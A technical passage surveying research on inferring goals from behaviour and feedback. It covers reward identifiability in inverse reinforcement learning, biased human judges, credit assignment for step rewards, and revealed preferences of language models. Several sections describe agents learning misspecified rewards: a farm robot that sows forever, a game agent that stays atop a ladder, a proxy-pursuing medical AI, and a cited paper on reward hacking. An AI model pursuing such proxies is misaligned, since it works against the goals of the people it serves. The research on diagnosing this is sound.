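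Every possible reward function fits the driver's behaviour, because we can pair it with the planner that ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result. It also limits how well an assistant can serve the driver. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, so choosing the wrong road can lower the driver's reward by as much as 2. If the better road is worth 1 and the other −1, an assistant that tosses a coin gets 0 on average, which is 1 less than the better road gives. No other method guarantees a smaller loss. More generally, without further assumptions, any method the assistant uses will lose at least half the largest possible amount under some reward function.

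### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the facts, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any program that produces a fitting pair of planner and reward needs very little extra code to produce the policy, because it only has to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.

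The degenerate pairs come very close to this limit. Adding a few symbols to a program for the driver's policy turns it into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does. Reversing both signs takes only a few more symbols.

The sign trick also works on the true pair. Suppose the driver wants to arrive early and plans imperfectly. We can replace the reward with its negative, and the planner with one that reverses the sign of any reward and then does what the true planner would do. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. But an assistant that accepted this pair would try to make the driver late.

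Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones because it must specify how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to include how much of each price was due to this bias, information the degenerate pairs don't need.

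The argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do everywhere, so watching the person in more environments can't help unless the observer also knows how the person plans. If the coast road closes and the driver takes a mountain road, each degenerate recipe also accounts for the new choice.

### How strong is the argument?

The length of a program depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum. That seems fair, though they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

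The claim that the true pair is more complex has less support than the rest of the argument and is presented as a conjecture. The shortest program that reproduces human behaviour might itself work by representing what people want and how they pursue it, in which case the true pair would be among the simplest. Its negative would be only a few symbols longer, but the usual simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. Simplicity might therefore favour the true pair, but nobody has shown that it does, and such a small gap could reverse in a language that treats costs as basic instead of rewards.

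Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not a pair in which the driver acts by reflex on some roads and follows a fitted reward on the others.

A more practical reply is that modest assumptions about people are enough. Armstrong and Mindermann, who are sympathetic to this reply, point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions. For example, if we assume that people usually serve their own goals better than they would by doing the opposite, we can reject the negated pair. But excluding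 degenerate pairs one at a time leaves others that are nearly as bad, so we need assumptions about which mistakes people make.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose one such assumption, resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Acting from habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. An observer who accepts this assumption can predict which errors are likely and give more weight to decisions made after long thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but they don't prove it. Resource rationality is more promising than a list of known biases, which would mislead the observer about any bias that psychologists had missed.

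### Beliefs and values in a single choice

Choices often mislead because the chooser has false beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a choice reveals a preference only if we know what the chooser believes. Romeo chooses death when he could have had a life with Juliet. This doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her, because he thinks she is already dead.

Beliefs and values can trade off exactly. Suppose a doctor must either treat a patient as ill or send the patient home, and thinks the probability of illness is p. If she minimizes expected cost, she treats the patient when

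p × (cost of missing an illness) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

Her decision to treat therefore shows that she considers a missed illness more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm:

| Her probability of illness | A missed illness must be worse than a false alarm by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |

An observer who sees only that a doctor treated a patient can't tell whether the doctor is very afraid of missing an illness or just thinks this patient is probably ill.

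In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, one choice fits two opposite goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls, so both players show their cards and the better hand wins. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold both tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them.

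If we could inspect the procedure in Alice's head, we might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But to interpret it, we would need to know what its parts represent. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's hand. We would then know what she believes about his hand, but we would still be assuming that she acts sensibly on that belief.

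### What a fallible judge's scores contain

The same reasoning applies to judges, with a way of marking in place of the planner. Carla's table of answers may have passed because the examiner cared only about those answers, or because the examiner wanted a program that really sorts and mistook the table for one. An examiner of either kind would give the same mark, though they would want different programs.

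Averaging over many judgments removes random slips but not a consistent bias. Suppose a judge compares two answers, A and B, and A is better by 1 under the intended objective. B is longer, and the judge unknowingly gives the longer answer a bonus of 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge will prefer B about 73 percent of the time. A developer who fits a reward model to unlimited comparisons from this judge will conclude that B is better by 1. The model will fit perfectly, so the developer can't detect the mistake from the data.

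The party being judged can also cause the error. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a manipulative advertisement that leads people to buy a product. The buyers may want the product, or the advertisement may have made them act against their own preferences. Both explanations fit the sales, but only the first means that the advertisement served its audience.

### Judging what will happen next

Judges often compare fragments of an episode, such as short video clips of a robot. The standard choice model scores each fragment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it, and so leaves no room for the judge's beliefs about what comes next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose using the bootstrapped return instead, which adds the value V that the judge expects from the fragment's last state onwards:

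score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In a simple version, seven squares form a row, the treasure is at the right-hand end, and the robot starts on the second square from the left. Each step costs 1. Fragment A shows one step to the left, and fragment B shows two steps to the right. Some judges may mistakenly believe that a robot leaving the left-hand end reappears at the right:

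| Score | Fragment A | Fragment B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | A |
| Bootstrapped return, judge knows there is no shortcut | −7 | −5 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, judge believes in the shortcut | −2 | −5 | A |

The partial return favours A only because A is shorter. A sensible judge who wants the treasure and knows the grid would choose B.

Knox and colleagues proposed a third score, regret, which measures how far each step falls short of the best one available. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses regret to simulate human judges, citing evidence from 2022 that it predicts people's preferences better than partial return. But Marklund and Van Roy show that inferring rewards from regret goes wrong when the judge has false beliefs. If a judge who believes in the shortcut prefers A, a learner that knows the grid and assumes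 the judge does too will infer that something at the left-hand end is rewarding.

The bootstrapped model can assign the judge's mistake to V and leave r correct. Comparisons can separate r from V because V counts only once, at the end of a fragment. If two fragments end on the same square, V cancels and the judge's preference depends only on the rewards along the way. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a pair (r, V) reproduces all of a person's preferences between fragments, then r ranks complete futures as the person does. The proof assumes that the person's goals have the form of a reward function and that the person judges every fragment by one consistent picture of the future. That picture may be false, but the starting point must stop mattering in it in the long run. A judge who is inattentive or prefers longer clips may not meet these conditions.

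### When means look like ends

Assuming the wrong choice model can turn a reasonable judge's preferences into a harmful reward function. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider judges who choose by bootstrapped return and a learner that assumes they choose by partial return. They prove that if the judges compare single steps from the same starting state, and these comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Because the steps share a starting state, the judges' preference depends only on the values of the states the steps lead to, and the learner treats those values as rewards.

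Suppose a farm robot waits for suitable weather, which has a 10 percent chance of coming at each step. It then sows for one step at a cost of 1. It can sow again or go on to harvest, which earns 13, and then it has to wait again. On average, each cycle takes 12 steps and earns 12, or 1 per step. If we set the value of waiting to 0, the other values follow:

| State | True reward | Value, which the learner takes for the reward |
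|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Sowing | −1 | 10 |
| Harvesting | 13 | 12 |

Sowing has a high value because a harvest usually follows. But a robot trained on the last column would earn about 1.8 per step from repeating the full cycle and 10 per step from only sowing, so it would sow forever. Its true reward would then be −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

In this example, the robot prefers to sow forever even if the learned reward is 80 percent true reward and only 20 percent value. Marklund and colleagues prove that any share of value, however small, has the same effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. Their theorems about this outcome cover only this three-state environment, though they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely reach the rewarding states but can stay in a promising one.

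In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an agent trained on people's comparisons of short clips that climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy attributes this to a learned reward that made reaching the top a goal in itself.

### Measuring a language model's beliefs and costs

Another approach is to ask the chooser for its beliefs and then fit its values to its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using four stylized medical tasks about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each case, they asked a model how likely the condition was and separately asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

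They then chose the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral to make the decisions as likely as possible, given the stated probabilities. Their choice model assumes that the probability of each decision is proportional to exp(−expected cost). The amount of randomness in the decisions is unknown, so the data determine only the ratios between the costs.

The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one under various costs and the relevant probabilities:

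| Model | Costs the model stated | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, its own probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, correct probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs described the decisions better than the models' own statements did, partly because the researchers chose the fitted costs to match those decisions. High consistency can also be weak evidence. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, which a deferral cost near zero easily explains. Still, the stated costs matched the decisions poorly enough to show that we can't learn what these models optimize just by asking them.

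Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The implied ratios usually moved in the right direction, but they often undershot or overshot the target. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning.

Giving a model the correct probability should change only its beliefs, but the implied costs changed too, and the models acted as if the cost of deferring had risen. When the researchers predicted the benefit of the correct probabilities while holding costs fixed, their predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual benefit (−0.26). When they used the costs fitted after the change, the correlation was 0.75. A split into beliefs and costs can therefore describe a model's decisions under one prompt but fail to predict them under another.

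The method assumes that the model acts on the probabilities it states. Adding random noise of about 10 percent to these probabilities changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5 percent, but a consistent distortion could matter much more. If a model diagnoses an illness whenever it reports a probability of at least 10 percent, it seems to treat a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it is acting on a probability of 20 percent when it reports 10 percent, the correct factor is four.

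### How much harm does a slightly wrong choice model do?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which errors the standard choice models tolerate. They assume a learner sees a person's whole policy and finds a reward function that would produce it under the assumed choice model. The model tolerates an error if the inferred reward is still guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, to rank all policies the same way.

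| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann: better actions are exponentially more likely | Any, as long as every action is possible and the best ones are the most likely | Only a wrong level of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy: the person trades reward against keeping actions varied | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on variety |

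These results assume that the learner knows how the environment works and how much the person discounts the future. If the learner is wrong about either, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover even the best policies. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that even a small mistake about either can cause a large error in the inferred reward, though they had presumed otherwise in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. No error bound below 0.5 holds for every reward function, however small the mistake about the discount factor or the environment.

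To see why, suppose someone can borrow £900 now and repay £1,000 next year. With a discount factor of 0.90, the repayment counts as £900 today, so the person is indifferent to the loan. With a factor of 0.91, it counts as £910, so the loan costs £10 and the person turns it down. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.90 will think the person must dislike something else about the loan. If the loan is a hundred times larger, the observer has to infer a dislike worth at least £1,000. The mistake about the discount factor is still only 0.01, but it can outweigh everything else the person cares about. The loan is a form of potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only if the discount factor is exactly right.

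Small errors in the observed behaviour can distort the inferred ranking even more, making it nearly the opposite of the true one. For example, someone who picks tea over coffee 50.1 percent of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who picks it 49.9 percent of the time, but under the Boltzmann model the first prefers tea and the second prefers coffee. Confusing the two would do little harm, since neither cares much which drink they get.

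These are all worst-case results, so a single badly behaved reward function is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that an observer might avoid the problem by ruling out such functions in advance. For instance, if only one transition carries reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so a mistake about it does no harm. But this works only if the observer hasn't ruled out the true reward function.

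## Which added assumptions or data narrow the answer?

If many objectives fit a record, an observer can narrow them down by collecting different data or by assuming more. An assumption is safer if the same data could have refuted it, because a good fit then counts in its favour. Several standard assumptions fit any data, so they produce a single answer without any evidence that it is right.

### What behaviour fixes under a known choice model

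Suppose we know how an agent turns rewards into actions. In a common choice model, the probability of action a in state s is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

Here Q(s,a) is the reward r(s,a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and V(s) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Economists derive this formula by assuming that private random shocks make each action more or less attractive, while computer scientists derive it by assuming that the agent values variety in its actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models predict the same behaviour.

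Taking logarithms gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

A long enough record shows how often the agent takes each action and where each action leads, but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for every choice of V, exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour. The rewards for any two choices of V differ by potential shaping, so behaviour determines the rewards only up to shaping. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved the economists' version in 2002. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards but only n(k − 1) independent action probabilities, which leaves one free number per state.

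In a single environment, this choice model can fit any behaviour that includes every action, because we can set V to zero and use log π(a|s) as the reward.

For example, a cleaning robot works in a flat with a kitchen and a study. At each step it stays where it is or tries the door, which always opens. Its discount factor is 0.5, and in both rooms it tries the door half the time. At least two sets of rewards explain this:

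| Room and action | Indifferent robot | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen, try the door | 0 | 3 |
| Study, stay | 0 | −3 |
| Study, try the door | 0 | −6 |

The rival rewards come from shaping with a potential of 6 for the study, which makes being in the study worth 6 less than being in the kitchen. When the robot decides whether to leave the kitchen, discounting reduces that loss to 3, and the 3 points for trying the door exactly offset it.

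### Anchor actions and state-only rewards

Economists usually remove the remaining freedom with an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward they take as known. If staying earns 0 in both rooms, the rival explanation is out. In general, setting the anchor's reward to zero turns the formula above into

V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | anchor] − log π(anchor|s),

which has exactly one solution. For the robot, V = 0.5V + log 2, so V is about 1.39 in both rooms and trying the door earns 0.

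Kang calls the anchor a normalization, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can explain. But this also means that behaviour can't show that the anchor is wrong, so support for it has to come from outside the record. If staying in the study actually has a reward of −3, the observer will still conclude that all the rewards are zero, and will mispredict what the robot does when the door starts to jam.

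Assuming that rewards depend only on the state also narrows the answer. Shaping must then change the rewards for staying and for trying the door by the same amount, so both actions must lead to the same expected potential. Since they lead to different rooms, the rooms must have equal potential, which fixes the rewards up to a constant.

Behaviour can refute this assumption. A robot that leaves the kitchen because it likes the study should be as reluctant to leave the study as it is eager to leave the kitchen. If it tries the door 73 percent of the time in the kitchen, it must try it 27 percent of the time in the study. A robot that tries the door 73 percent of the time in both rooms must care about the action itself.

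Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to separate reward from potential. It trains a classifier to tell an expert's steps from a learner's, using a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the score equals log π(a|s), which the expert's behaviour already revealed. Recovering the reward from the score also requires a reward that depends only on the state, a deterministic environment, and states that are sufficiently connected and covered by the data.

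A deadline can help if rewards stay the same from step to step and we know what the final state is worth. At the last step, the robot's choice depends only on immediate rewards. One step earlier, it also depends on the value of the room where the robot will end up, so comparing the two steps separates reward from value. Cao and colleagues prove that this works only if the agent could reach every state after the same number of steps. Text generation doesn't meet this condition, because an unfinished text of ten tokens can occur only after ten steps.

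### Watching the same objective in two environments

Suppose we also observe the robot in a second flat, where the door jams half the time. An indifferent robot still tries the door half the time. A robot with the rival rewards tries it 73 percent of the time in the kitchen and 27 percent in the study. In the kitchen, this robot still collects 3 points for each attempt, but only half of its attempts take it to the study, so the points more than make up for the loss.

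No other shaping would survive both flats either. Suppose the potentials Φ in the first flat and Ψ in the second change every reward by the same amount. For staying, this requires −0.5Φ = −0.5Ψ in each room, so Φ and Ψ are equal. For trying the door in the kitchen, it requires

0.5Φ(study) − Φ(kitchen) = 0.25Φ(study) + 0.25Φ(kitchen) − Φ(kitchen),

so Φ(study) = Φ(kitchen). Only a constant potential is left, which adds the same number to every reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general condition in these terms: the observer can identify the rewards if no non-trivial pair of potentials fits both environments.

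Cao and colleagues prove that when two environments meet this condition, either exactly one reward function fits both, up to a constant, or none does. Because it's possible that none fits, the assumption of a shared objective can be tested. In the robot's case, the log-odds of trying the door, log[p/(1 − p)], summed over the two rooms, must be the same in both flats, because differences in value between the rooms cancel. If the robot tried the door half the time in both rooms of the first flat and 73 percent of the time in both rooms of the second, no reward function could explain its behavior in both flats.

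The two environments must also differ enough to matter in practice. If the second door jammed only 1 percent of the time, the rival rewards would predict that the robot tries the kitchen door 50.4 percent of the time instead of 50. Telling these apart would take tens of thousands of observations.

In earlier work, Kareem Amin and colleagues (2016 and 2017) let the observer choose a series of environments and recovered rewards that depend only on the state, up to a constant and a scale factor. The scale remains undetermined because their agents make no random choices.

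Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. They set up a system of linear equations for the unknown values in both environments and check that its rank is one less than the number of unknowns. In a grid of 100 cells, observing two agents was enough when one agent's moves went astray at random 40 percent of the time and the other's 20 percent. Two agents in the same environment with different discount factors can also be enough, under the same condition as for identifying a state-only reward from a single agent.

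But no number of environments will identify the rewards if part of the state changes independently of the rest of the state and the agent's actions. Suppose a delivery robot's reward is lower when it rains. The robot can't affect the weather, so in every climate it behaves exactly like a robot whose reward doesn't depend on rain. Rolland and colleagues note that such variables are common in economics, where firms face changes in demand and in the stock market.

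This ambiguity may do no harm, because the observer may still be able to predict the best policy in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward function that fits the old environments gives the right policy in the new one exactly when watching an agent there would not narrow the rewards further. In a grid where wind blew the agent about, watching four agents with different wind patterns did not identify the rewards, but watching a fifth would not have narrowed them further. In their model of a firm's investment decisions, data from two settings with mild swings in productivity were enough to predict behaviour when productivity was much more volatile.

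With enough variation in the data, an observer may not need to infer rewards. Rawat and Rust note that economists can predict the effects of some policies directly from past changes in similar policies. The Danish car tax had varied too little for that.

### Features, sparsity and low rank

Without a second environment, an observer can assume that the rewards have a simple structure, usually a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the cleaning robot's rewards have one weight for being in the study and another for trying the door. Two weights can match any pair of frequencies, so data from the first flat would identify both weights but could not refute the choice of features, whereas data from the second flat could.

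In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its new investment. Without this assumption, the equations had rank 552, short of the 799 required for identification. Once they added it, data from two settings determined the rewards exactly, leaving no free constant. But the assumption was true in this model. If an observer leaves out something the agent cares about, the weights on the other features may absorb its effect, and the resulting rewards may be misleading in a new environment.

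Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that change over time, as when an animal explores, gets thirsty and heads for water. If rewards can change at every step, even more explanations fit the same behaviour, so they choose the one with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode and adds a change only when the same rewards can no longer explain the behaviour. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes and runs in polynomial time.

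The algorithm can need a huge amount of data. In a grid of 25 cells with episodes of 50 steps, the true rewards changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes when it had the agent's exact policy or 8 million recorded episodes. With 200,000 episodes it found about one, because simpler explanations still fitted the data within the margin of error.

Their second method doesn't need the features in advance. It assumes that the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few unknown features, so a table with one column of rewards per time step has low rank. Minimizing rank directly is hard, so they minimize a convex substitute. In one test, they learned rewards from the exact policy in an open grid and used them to predict behaviour in a grid with barriers. The predictions scored −1.2516 in log-likelihood (higher is better), compared with −1.2495 for the true rewards and −1.3236 and −1.3546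 for two older methods.

Preferring the simplest explanation is a rule for choosing among rewards that fit the data, so the data can't refute it. An explanation with enough changes or features will always fit. If an observer commits in advance to a limit, such as "at most two changes", the data could contradict it.

### Dividing a final score between steps

When the only evidence is a score for the whole episode, any method that produces step scores has to add a rule for dividing the credit. The rules can disagree completely about the same episode. Take the repair agent that chooses a file, a function and a patch, and passes only if all three are right:

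| Rule | Credit for the three steps of a passing repair | Credit when only the patch is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the score | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Weakest step | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Change in the chance of passing | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.25, −0.5 |

Under equal shares, choosing the right file gets no credit if any later choice is wrong. The weakest-step rule scores each step by whether the work so far contains a mistake. The last rule scores each step by how much it changes the chance of passing, here for an agent that chooses at random. These scores depend on which agent completes the task. For an agent that makes each choice correctly 90 percent of the time, choosing the right file scores 0.081 instead of 0.125, and choosing the wrong patch scores −0.9 instead of −0.5.

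Jia and colleagues used the weakest-step rule to train a model to find mistakes in mathematical solutions. The rule alone doesn't identify where a failed solution went wrong. All four repairs that start with the wrong file fail, but the same scores would also fit a correct file followed by four wrong patches. To exclude such explanations, Jia and colleagues assume a limit on how much more often a sound beginning appears in failed solutions than in successful ones. Under this assumption, the wrong file can't be a sound beginning because it never leads to a pass. They prove that the true step labels are then the unique best fit, if the model gives enough weight to the step that looks worst.

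On a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, the larger model averaged 40.2 out of 100, compared with 38.1 for the best rival method that learned from outcomes. The comparison used some information about steps, because the weight on the worst step was chosen by checking results on one of the benchmark's four parts, which has step labels. The method still does worse than models trained on human labels for individual steps.

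A further experiment suggests why. Jia and colleagues took solutions that people had labelled step by step and passed each solution only if every step was sound. A model trained on these overall marks with the weakest-step rule performed nearly as well as one trained on the step labels themselves. In ordinary training data, the rule does not hold for some solutions because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer.

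The common training method GRPO also divides credit between steps, although it appears to give every token in an answer the same credit. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that when several attempts begin with the same words, GRPO has the same effect as a process reward that gives those words the average score of the attempts that share them. The proof assumes a common variant of GRPO with one update per batch. Suppose three attempts open file a and score 1, 0 and 0, while three others open file b and score 1, 1 and 0. The group average is 1/2, but attempts that open file a average only 1/3, so training makes opening file a less likely, even though one of those attempts passed. This division of credit adds no information because it is only another way to write the same update.

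Final scores can't refute any of these rules, because each rule can assign credit to the steps for any set of scores. Human labels for single steps could refute them, because the labels add evidence about the steps. For example, marking the file as right and the patch as wrong would contradict the rule of equal shares. But the labels are judgements, so they include any errors the judges make.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

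A reward function that fits one environment perfectly can be useless in another. The problem is worst if rewards can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. Suppose the robot gets 100 points when the door jams and loses 100 when it opens. In the flat where the door jams half the time, trying the door earns 0 on average, the same as for an indifferent robot. In the flat where the door always opens, every attempt loses 100 points.

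Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ even slightly from the old ones, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can give any average reward in the new one. If the door opened 51 percent of the time instead of 50, rewards of plus and minus 5,000 would change the average by 100. An observer can limit the problem by assuming that rewards are never that large, or avoid this form of it by assuming that rewards don't depend on where the action leads. Shaping can still cause wrong predictions under the second assumption, as it did with the rival rewards.

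An observer who knows an agent's objective may still be unable to predict what the agent will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that maximizes a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. The paper examines which decisions an observer can rule out after the environment changes.

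In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. During training, 40 percent of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 works for half of them. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that gives everyone this level. Nobody has seen what the drug does to the other 60 percent, so the AI could believe anything about them:

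| Treatment | Lowest success rate it could expect | Highest success rate it could expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 100% |

The AI could therefore think treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40, and its past behaviour doesn't show which. If 80 percent of patients had started at this level, with the same results, treatment 1 would have to work for at least 80 percent and treatment 0 for at most 60 percent, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

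Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in several environments can narrow these ranges. But if the agent knows only that something about its patients' blood pressure has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The ranges also widen if the agent has learned to pursue a proxy. Suppose that when a treatment works, the proxy counts it as a success at least 90 percent of the time. The agent could then prefer treatment 0 by up to 64 points instead of 40. If nothing connects the proxy to the real measure, the observer can't use past behaviour to predict what the agent will do.

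### The assumptions compared

The first six rows of this table assume that the observer knows the choice model, the discount factor and how the environment works.

| Added assumption or data | What it identifies | Could the same data refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further, one environment | Rewards up to potential shaping | No, if the agent sometimes takes every action |
| An anchor action with a known reward in each state | All rewards | No |
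| Rewards depend only on the state | Rewards up to a constant, if actions differ enough in where they lead | Yes |
| The same rewards in two sufficiently different environments | Rewards up to a constant | Yes |
| Known features | The weights, if there are few enough features | Yes, if there are fewer weights than the data could fit |
| As few changes or features as possible | One of the simplest reward functions that fit | No, unless the observer sets the number in advance |
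| A rule for dividing final scores | Credit for each step, according to the rule | No |
| Human labels for single steps | The judges' view of those steps | Repeated labels could show that judges disagree |
| A known objective and accurate beliefs about the training environment | A range for how strongly the agent prefers one decision to another elsewhere | Yes, if the agent makes poor decisions in training |
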